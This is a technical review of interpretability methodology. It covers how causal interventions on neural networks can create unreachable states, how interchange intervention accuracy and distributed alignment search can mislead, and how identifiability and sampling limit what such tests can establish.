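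*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a disc like this one to show that the problem is hard to avoid. Unless the ordinary activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, swapping a single coordinate between some pair of them will produce an activation outside the ordinary set.

Interventions on simulators can also create impossible states. If 70% of people are infected in one run of an epidemic model and 60% have recovered in another, copying the infected share into the second run makes the population shares add up to at least 130%. The equations still produce a curve from that state, but it describes an epidemic that could not happen.

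### The right answer by the wrong route

An unreachable state can also make a wrong explanation look right. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ hold $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron has no connection to the output, the second is zero for every input, and the third carries $x$ to the output.

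Suppose a tester swaps activations along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the swap changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had changed to 5. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is perfect, although neither neuron carries the signal to the output in a normal run. The first neuron differs between the two runs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, which can affect the output but normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second neuron's direction dormant.

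They found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched the hidden neurons of a feedforward layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant for the task. The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later in the model. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

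| What the tester swaps | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward layer, most of the effect depended on a component that has no effect on later layers, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the feedforward layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, so such a direction doesn't depend on training. They acknowledge that the layer might really hold two signals that normally cancel out, but consider this less likely.

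### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the activations that inputs produce will generally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part.

They illustrate this with the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they remove the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, a swap from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the check would reject the right neuron. However, this result depends on leaving the shortened direction at a length below 1. If a tester rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. So the check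 can't identify the right direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because it includes the whole-layer swap and the random weights.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the feedforward direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They correctly note that a preference can fall by half when the probability of the right name only drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 began with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in its preference would reduce those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues consider this a large effect for a single component, since several components usually contribute to the answer.

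Another of the reply's criticisms seems right. In a separate experiment on facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that simply makes the model give the source's answer would pass this test.

The two teams largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, they got an IIA of 4% in the feedforward layer and 70% in the residual stream. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, someone who concluded from the first search that GPT-2 normally uses the feedforward layer to track the names would probably be wrong.

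### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues tested how far activations move from their ordinary values under three common methods: DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They measured this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. All three methods produced larger distances than a baseline that compared ordinary activations with each other.

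An intervention can create a state far from any the system would reach without making the test misleading. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a value, replacing 8 with 3 doesn't undermine a claim about their output, even if 3 never occurs alongside the other values in that run. Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway (a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary runs) or makes the network respond differently to some later change in context.

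In one of their examples, four numbers feed three neurons:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\, 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\, h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

A network computes three neurons from a state of four numbers and answers "A" if the neurons add up to more than zero. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is zero for all four states. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then answers "A", but only because the third neuron has risen to 0.5. A tester who looks only at the answer would think the intervention had reproduced how the network recognises class A.

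To reduce this divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average ordinary activations that have the variable values $H$ predicts after the swap, and penalise the swapped activation's distance from that average. On the task in which Alpaca judges prices, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty also discourages harmless divergence, and they caution that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

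### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps work through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so they don't change the models' ordinary answers. Switching them off after a swap shows whether the swap depended on them.

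One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS trained on models with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of its successes on this task relied mainly on those pathways. DAS searches for whatever changes the answer, and the planted pathway was often easier to use than the model's own.

Distance from ordinary activations was a poor warning sign. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to their nearest ordinary activation than genuine successes were. This casts doubt on automatic checks that use distance. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), labels a patch pernicious if the activation is unusual by a distance measure and the effect is large. A genuine cause can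 meet both conditions, and a patch that uses a hidden pathway may not look unusual.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a better control. Its interventions changed a model's stated confidence when applied at one position in the text. At the next position, they moved the activations about equally far but had markedly different effects. This is good evidence that general disruption didn't cause the change in confidence, but it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the first of the two positions.

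Liu and Chen's own test is applied to the later layers instead. They repeat the intervention but hold each later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the model's preference disappears. The test separated genuine from false successes well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

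In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of false successes that used in-range pathways. In one exception, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, and about 30% of its few successes on a grammar task seemed to depend on out-of-range activity. They call these cases candidates because the true mechanism is unknown.

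### Why test unreachable states at all?

Some wrong explanations fail only in states that the system never reaches by itself. In the household simulator, $do(B = 2)$ created such a state, two heaters running on a warm day, and showed that the rival model was wrong. Méloux and colleagues give an explanation that is wrong only about a value no ordinary input produces, so showing its error also requires such a state.

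Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what testers can miss when they change one part at a time. Suppose part $B$ of a network copies part $A$, and both are 0 in the base run. Someone claims that the output is $A + B$, but it is really

$$A + B + A(B - A).$$

The last term is zero if a tester changes only $A$, because $B$ follows it, or only $B$, because $A$ is still 0. The tester can detect the term by setting $A = 1$ and $B = 3$, which makes the output 6 instead of 4.

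Kadu and colleagues looked for the corresponding term in 185 recorded runs of three language models. In 171 of them, a difference of this kind would have been over ten times larger, in mean square, under joint changes than under single ones. This measures how visible such an interaction would be, not whether one exists. They also directly tested two groups of attention heads from the Mary-and-John circuit. In the median run, changing a head in the first group altered the effect of a head in the second by only 2.62% of its typical size. Testing one head at a time would have missed little there, but they had to run the joint interventions to establish that.

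The right choice of states depends on the claim being tested. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the second neuron contributes nothing to the output for any input, but setting it to 2 adds 4 to the output. This intervention refutes the claim that the neuron can't affect the output, which is about the mechanism in general. It is no evidence against the claim that the neuron contributes nothing for any input, because that claim is only about normal behaviour.

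An engineer who plans to control a model by overwriting its activations needs the general kind of explanation, because this will create unusual states. Liu and Chen accept that out-of-range activity may not be a problem for the claim that a set of directions is sufficient to control behaviour, but it is a problem for the claim that the model normally uses those directions.

It is also hard to show that a state is unreachable. In the toy network, this follows from the weights. For a language model, a tester usually knows only that a sample of prompts didn't produce the state. Liu and Chen's planted neurons are inactive on the test prompts, but another prompt might activate them. A strange response to a forced state may therefore be a warning about inputs that nobody has tried.

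### What the remedies give up

One remedy is to choose low-level values from real runs. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) defines setting a high-level variable as drawing the low-level state from its natural distribution given that value. To set total cholesterol to 200, a tester would use the LDL and HDL levels of a random person whose total is 200. The result then depends on the population, and the test never covers values that don't occur. When the tester sets several variables, the method draws each one independently, so it can still create unnatural combinations. Copying a layer's entire state from one run avoids unnatural combinations within the layer, but it changes every variable the layer holds, so the tester can't isolate one.

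Another remedy is to restrict interventions to the region that ordinary activations occupy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface on which they normally lie. This gave more natural outputs than moving them in a straight line, which passes through regions far from ordinary behaviour. But the tester has to estimate the region, and a bad estimate can mislead. In the example with three neurons, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two A states, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network then no longer answers "A", and they take this to confirm that the hidden pathway was responsible. However, no input produces this midpoint either, and the network doesn't classify it as A even though it is halfway between two states that it does classify as A.

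A penalty is more flexible, because it lets DAS leave the ordinary region if the gain in accuracy is large enough. Liu and Chen tested a penalty on unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers. On the pronoun task with out-of-range pathways, it reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions the model really uses, there were fewer successes, and at least 92% of them still relied on the planted pathways. So a penalty can steer DAS towards a genuine mechanism if one is available, but a success under the penalty doesn't prove that DAS has found it.

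Testers can report one score for states that resemble ordinary runs and another for forced states. An explanation that scores well on ordinary states and badly on forced ones may still be a good account of normal behaviour, but an engineer shouldn't rely on it to predict the effects of editing the network.

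## Can incompatible explanations pass the same test?

Most of the tests so far compared one right explanation with one wrong one. Someone studying an unfamiliar system may face a harder problem if several incompatible explanations all pass. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence can determine its value. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't work out either number, however precisely we measure the total. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out its rivals.

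*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why explanations often aren't identifiable. The first is underspecification, which means there is too little evidence to choose between them. The household's logs fitted both the original model and its rival because nobody had touched the heaters. The second is overdetermination, which means the system has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Several different explanations can then seem to work even when a tester intervenes. Underspecification mostly affects methods that only read a network's activations, such as probes, while overdetermination mostly affects methods that disable or swap its parts.

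### Two pathways to one output

The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates overdetermination with a very small network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A := X, \qquad B := X, \qquad Y := A \lor B.$$

$Y$ always equals $X$, and either node alone is enough to make them equal. There are four possible circuits: neither node, $A$ only, $B$ only, or both. Each circuit is a simplified model that fixes the nodes outside it at 0, so interventions on those nodes have no effect.

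Suppose a tester disables everything outside a circuit and checks whether the output is still right. The circuit with only $A$ passes because $Y = A = X$. The circuit with only $B$ passes for the same reason, and the circuit with both nodes passes because the tester has disabled nothing. The empty circuit fails whenever $X$ is 1. Three circuits therefore pass the test, although they are incompatible explanations of whether $A$ and $B$ matter.

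Choosing the smallest survivor doesn't settle the matter. $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, so any rule that treats them alike ends in a tie. The rule also throws out the circuit with both nodes, which is the right one, as interventions on single nodes reveal:

| | No intervention, $X = 1$ | $do(A = 1)$, $X = 0$ | $do(B = 1)$, $X = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 |
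| $A$ only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both nodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 is an interchange intervention, because $A$ is 1 in a run with $X = 1$. So interchange interventions find the right circuit here, although the usual circuit test can't. But this network is tiny, so we can see which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup pathway may work only in some contexts, and a tester doesn't know in advance which interventions will expose it.

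### Stating the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state three choices: the questions, the class of explanations allowed and the measure of error. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on these choices. The score is again an average error over $\Pi$, but $\Pi$ can now include questions about what happens without an intervention. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If the lowest error is high, the class contains no good explanation.

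Familiar scores fit this scheme. For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the questions are interchange interventions, and the class contains every permitted way of matching the variables of $H$ to places in the network. For a linear probe, the questions involve no interventions, and the class contains every linear rule for reading a variable from the activations.

Suppose some explanation in the class answers every question perfectly. Adding questions can then rule out explanations that passed before, but it can't let new ones pass, because an explanation that is right about the longer list is also right about the shorter one. Repeating the same questions doesn't rule out any more explanations, so a million circuit tests on the two-node network would leave the same three.

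The argument fails if no explanation is perfect. Suppose $H_1$ gets only one question wrong, $H_2$ gets only a different question wrong, and the two errors count equally. Dropping the question that $H_2$ gets wrong makes $H_2$ score better than $H_1$, even though $H_2$ is no better an explanation than before.

A researcher can also get a unique answer by narrowing the class of explanations. For example, someone who considers only circuits consisting of $A$ alone will always find that $A$ is the circuit. Readers need to know about that assumption. When the questions don't rule out all but one explanation, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all that remain. For the usual circuit test, that means reporting that either pathway is enough.

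### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can check every candidate explanation if the network is small enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched in two ways for explanations made of logic gates.

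In one search, they looked for circuits first. They ran every possible part of the network as if it were a complete network, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, which requires a cut-off between activations that mean "false" and activations that mean "true". The choice of cut-off can change which gate a neuron computes. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a cut-off between 0 and 1, the neuron computes "or", and with a cut-off between 1 and 2, it computes "and". An interpretation counted only if all the gates in the circuit were consistent with each other. The circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

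The other search began with the algorithms. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas that compute "exclusive or" from "and", "or" and "not". Two well-known ones are "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These give the same answers through different intermediate steps. When both inputs are true, "$a$ or $b$" is true, while "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$" are both false. The researchers tested two formulas by trying every way of matching their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each formula. So the test did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

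*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the map between a given pair of models isn't unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under matched interventions doesn't reveal where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. To find out, a researcher needs the separate groups of variables that constructive abstraction requires.

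When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they skipped the largest circuits. The median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the number levelled off after four gates.

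They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, it can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

These numbers are strong evidence against the tests, though the circuit search is the weaker evidence. It checks few things, much like the circuit test that both single nodes passed in the two-pathway network. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed interchange interventions. However, IIA includes no faithfulness test on the neurons left out of the match. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require a causal justification for leaving anything out, but they didn't measure how many of the 159 matches would meet them.

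### A map that can fit any algorithm

The matches in that study used groups of whole neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be even that simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has perfect IIA on every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

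1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
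5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof uses the map as a lookup table. If the earlier network that adds $x$, $y$ and $z$ meets these assumptions, we can choose a map that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, each of which is a code number for the entire input. In an ordinary run on (1, 2, 3), every coordinate then identifies (1, 2, 3).

Now the tester copies one coordinate from a run on (2, 4, 7). That coordinate identifies (2, 4, 7), while the others still identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we can choose which activations the map turns it into. If $H$ adds $x$ and $y$ first, it predicts $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$, so we choose activations from which the network outputs 9. If a rival explanation adds $y$ and $z$ first, it predicts $1 + 4 + 7 = 12$, so we choose activations that lead to 12. If we do this for every mixture, each explanation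 gets its own map and a perfect score on the same layer of the same network.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail, because some language models may have outputs that no activations can produce. A bigger limitation is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anybody could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

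In their experiments, maps of this kind were often easy to learn. The researchers used a reversible neural network as the map and trained it as DAS trains a rotation. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations had a much lower IIA in the network's third layer than in the earlier layers. This difference was evidence about where the network performs the computation, but it disappeared with the more flexible reversible map, which had close to perfect IIA in every layer. The reversible map even reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

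They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a version of the Mary-and-John task. One prompt was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The middle variable of $H$ records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible enough map, IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models had learned nothing, so they couldn't have been carrying out the algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

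In the task with pairs of objects, one explanation failed with every type of map. It simply copies the first object, and its IIA stayed at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too small to fit it. A learned map also failed when the test used names that had not appeared in its training. This suggests checking a map by training it on some names and testing it on others. The map should pass if it has found a general variable for word order, but not if it works like a lookup table.

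### Comparing a network with randomised copies

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Perfect IIA can be similarly misleading, since even random language models can reach it.

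The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the network. Suppose a tester makes $B$ copies with random weights, looks for the best explanation of each, and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the real network. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network beats all 100 randomised copies, $p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If every randomised copy has an IIA of 100%, as happened with the flexible map, then $k = B$ and $p = 1$, whatever the trained network scores.

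*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain information about grammar, because individual words reveal a lot about it and some of that information survives random layers.

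A third experiment used copies of a Pythia model that kept its word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input) and had random weights only in the later layers. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. By the last layer, this had fallen to about 38% in the copies and risen slightly in the trained model. So the trained later layers improve the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Copies with fully random weights could not have separated the contribution of the later layers from that of the embeddings, so researchers should state which kind of copy they used.

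The test takes few resources and researchers should probably use it routinely, but it can't distinguish between rival explanations of the same trained network. In the two-pathway network, the circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both nodes would all tend to outperform their counterparts in a network with random connections.

### Which maps should count?

An obvious response to the theorem is to restrict the map. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as a good measure should. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network represents the relevant features linearly. But some features seem to be non-linear, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A linear map could miss such a feature, while a flexible one could find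 features that aren't there, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. In their hypothetical example, a language model correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are". Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but doesn't connect it to anything later in the model. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

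Suppose the added neuron is $-3$ for a man and 3 for a woman. The value along another direction, the number direction, is $-1$ for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" whenever this value is above zero. The two values are $(-3, -1)$ for "the man next to the counter" and $(3, -1)$ for "the woman next to the counter". Swapping along the direction halfway between the neuron's direction and the number direction, from the woman's sentence into the man's, adds 3 to both values and gives $(0, 2)$. The model then writes "are", even though both subjects are singular, because the swap used a difference in gender to change the value along the number direction.

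Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It resembles the misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, but that direction needed a dormant neuron. Here, the model always uses the direction that changes the output, so a search for unusual pathways might find nothing wrong. In this toy example, a better choice of swaps would expose the false explanation, because it predicts "are" after a swap between two sentences about women, when the model still writes "is". But Sutter and colleagues report that DAS, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, also found parasite features in real language models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

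Philosophers met a version of this problem long before neural networks were common, when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. An early answer was that some mapping must exist from the system's states to the steps of the computation. Critics' "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too weak. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system. They accept that this leaves open which mappings to allow.

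One of their examples, which again uses the task with two pairs of objects, shows how much this choice matters. One algorithm checks each pair separately, giving $B_1$ and $B_2$, and answers 1 if these are equal. A second algorithm records the first check as $D_1$, computes the final answer in a single step as $D_2$, and copies $D_2$ to the output, so $D_1$ has no effect on the answer.

But a reversible map turns the second algorithm into the first. It sets $B_1$ equal to $D_1$, and sets $B_2$ to 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and to 0 otherwise. Suppose $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so the answer is 0. Changing $B_1$ to 0 should make the answer 1. Under the map, this means changing $D_1$ from 1 to 0 and $D_2$ from 0 to 1, so the edit meant to change only the first check also overwrites the final answer. The two algorithms exactly match if the tester allows such combined edits, but they don't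 match if the tester can set $D_1$ only by itself.

### Simplicity, truth and usefulness

Another reply is that scientists always have more than one theory that fits the data, and choose between them by simplicity and other virtues. These preferences are reasonable and can narrow the choice, but they may not leave just one theory. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out an explanation in their networks, and they ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. In the two-pathway network, preferring the smaller circuit led to the wrong answer.

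A realist holds that a network carries out one particular algorithm, whatever the tests can detect. None of the results above refutes this, but it doesn't help a tester who has 159 perfect matches and no evidence that favours one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because they want to find the true algorithm and not just a useful one.

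On the pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable as long as each serves its purpose. For example, physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Rival explanations of a network are comparable to these only if they agree on every question their users will ask. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the two-pathway network from ever outputting 1. The circuit with only $A$ implies that setting $A$ to 0 is enough, but the network will still output 1 through $B$ whenever $X$ is 1. An explanation that passed one test can therefore be useless for a different purpose, so calling an explanation useful, like calling it true, requires stating which questions it should answer.

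### Certifying that the survivors agree

The pragmatic view suggests a more modest goal. A user may not need a single explanation if all the surviving ones give the same answers to the questions that matter. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, developed a method for establishing this. It starts with every candidate that fits the existing observations, and a limit on the cost of interventions, where a larger departure from the observed case costs more. The tester then repeats three steps:

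1. Find the cheapest intervention about which two surviving candidates disagree.
2. Carry it out on the real system.
3. Discard every candidate that gave the wrong answer.

The process stops when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every intervention within the limit. If the true model was among the original candidates, no step can have removed it, so all the remaining candidates predict these results correctly. The tester can be certain of this without knowing which candidate is the true model.

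No amount of passive observation can provide such a guarantee. Suppose two candidates fit all possible observations but predict different results for 40% of interventions. A learner who only observes will give the same answers whichever candidate is true. Where the predictions differ, each answer is wrong under at least one candidate, so the learner is wrong about at least 20% of interventions in one of the two cases. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between such candidates.

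The networks used to test the method read images of three coloured digits. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below 5, it selects the digit on the left, and otherwise it selects the one on the right. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, higher digits were reddish and lower ones greenish, so a network could answer correctly from either shapes or colours.

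Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based ones 26% of the time, the same rate as colour-based answers, so the networks had learned to read the colours. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, this error fell to 3%, because the training data now included images for which the colour and shape rules gave different answers.

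For the main test, Khanzadeh and colleagues used 18 networks with a simpler design, in which a single unit summarises each digit. The tester doesn't know how that unit responds to shape and colour. For 15 of the networks, the candidates covered the right kind of explanation. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify agreement to within 0.05 in the output probability for all permitted changes up to a moderate cost. The researchers then checked the certificates by trying every permitted intervention. In all 1,728 runs, the certificate was correct whenever the true explanation was among the candidates, which was the case for 96% of the images.

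In the other three networks, every candidate explanation was wrong. The candidates all assumed that overwriting the pointer's unit would affect the answer, but it had no effect because these networks had a second, hidden pathway for the pointer. The method only tries interventions about which the candidates disagree, so it did not select interventions to test this shared assumption. When the tester could set the pointer's unit directly and the cost limit was high, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate.

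Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore recommend a separate check with randomly chosen interventions. Twenty of these exposed 69% of the false certificates. Random interventions can reveal a mistake that all the candidates share, much as a faithfulness test can reveal an influence that an explanation leaves out. However, they are inefficient for comparing known candidates, requiring about eight times the resources of the method's own choices in the main test.

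The method also depends on knowing where each variable is. In these networks every digit has its own unit, but in a language model a variable may be spread over many neurons, so the tester would first have to learn a map from neurons to variables. The candidates would then have to include different maps as well as different algorithms. If every reversible map were allowed, any algorithm that solves the task would match the network perfectly under some map.

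## How many interventions are enough?

A tester can check every input of the transformer that ranks three numbers, but an exhaustive check is rarely possible. A layer of 256 units has $2^{256}$ possible sets of units to swap, not counting the choice of inputs. Most published scores therefore come from a sample. An explanation's real score is its average over all the inputs and interventions that the claim covers. If its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 90% over 100 swaps, its real score could be 85% or 95%.

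Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a margin of error for any score between 0 and 1. If the tester draws $n$ trials independently, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the sample average differs from the real one by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\ln(2/\delta) \approx 3.689$. A margin of 0.05 then takes

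$$n = \frac{3.689}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738$$

trials. With 100 trials the margin is about 0.14, and halving any margin takes four times as many trials. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, although each trial takes longer in a larger network.

The trials must be independent. A tester with 28 prompts can make 756 ordered pairs, but one unusual prompt affects 54 of those pairs, so the real margin may be much wider than 0.05.

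### Catching a rare error

Suppose an explanation fails in a fraction $p$ of trials. The probability that $n$ trials all miss the error is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of cases, a tester needs 299 trials.

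Conversely, after $n$ trials without a disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. For 738 perfect trials that is 0.4%, much tighter than the 5% from Hoeffding's formula. Hoeffding's formula gives a looser limit because it allows for scores that vary as much as possible, while a score that is almost always perfect hardly varies.

Méloux and colleagues used their benchmark of ten systems to measure how many interventions a significance test needed to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. About 30 were enough for most systems. The gas simulation needed more because its measurements vary more between runs, yet each of its scores came from only ten samples, one of the smallest sample sizes in the benchmark. It was the slowest system, taking nearly half of the roughly 100 hours of computing for the main comparison.

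Thirty interventions are not always enough. Many of the benchmark's broken explanations, such as the one that ranks numbers in reverse order, are easy to catch because they are wrong about a large share of interventions. But an explanation that passes all thirty trials could still have an error rate of 9.5%.

Méloux and colleagues compiled ranking transformers for sequences of 2 to 15 numbers. The wrong explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, in which case it assigned that number the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a random sequence of $\ell$ different numbers, this happens with probability $1/\ell$, so the error becomes rarer as the sequence gets longer. The number of interventions needed grew linearly with $\ell$.

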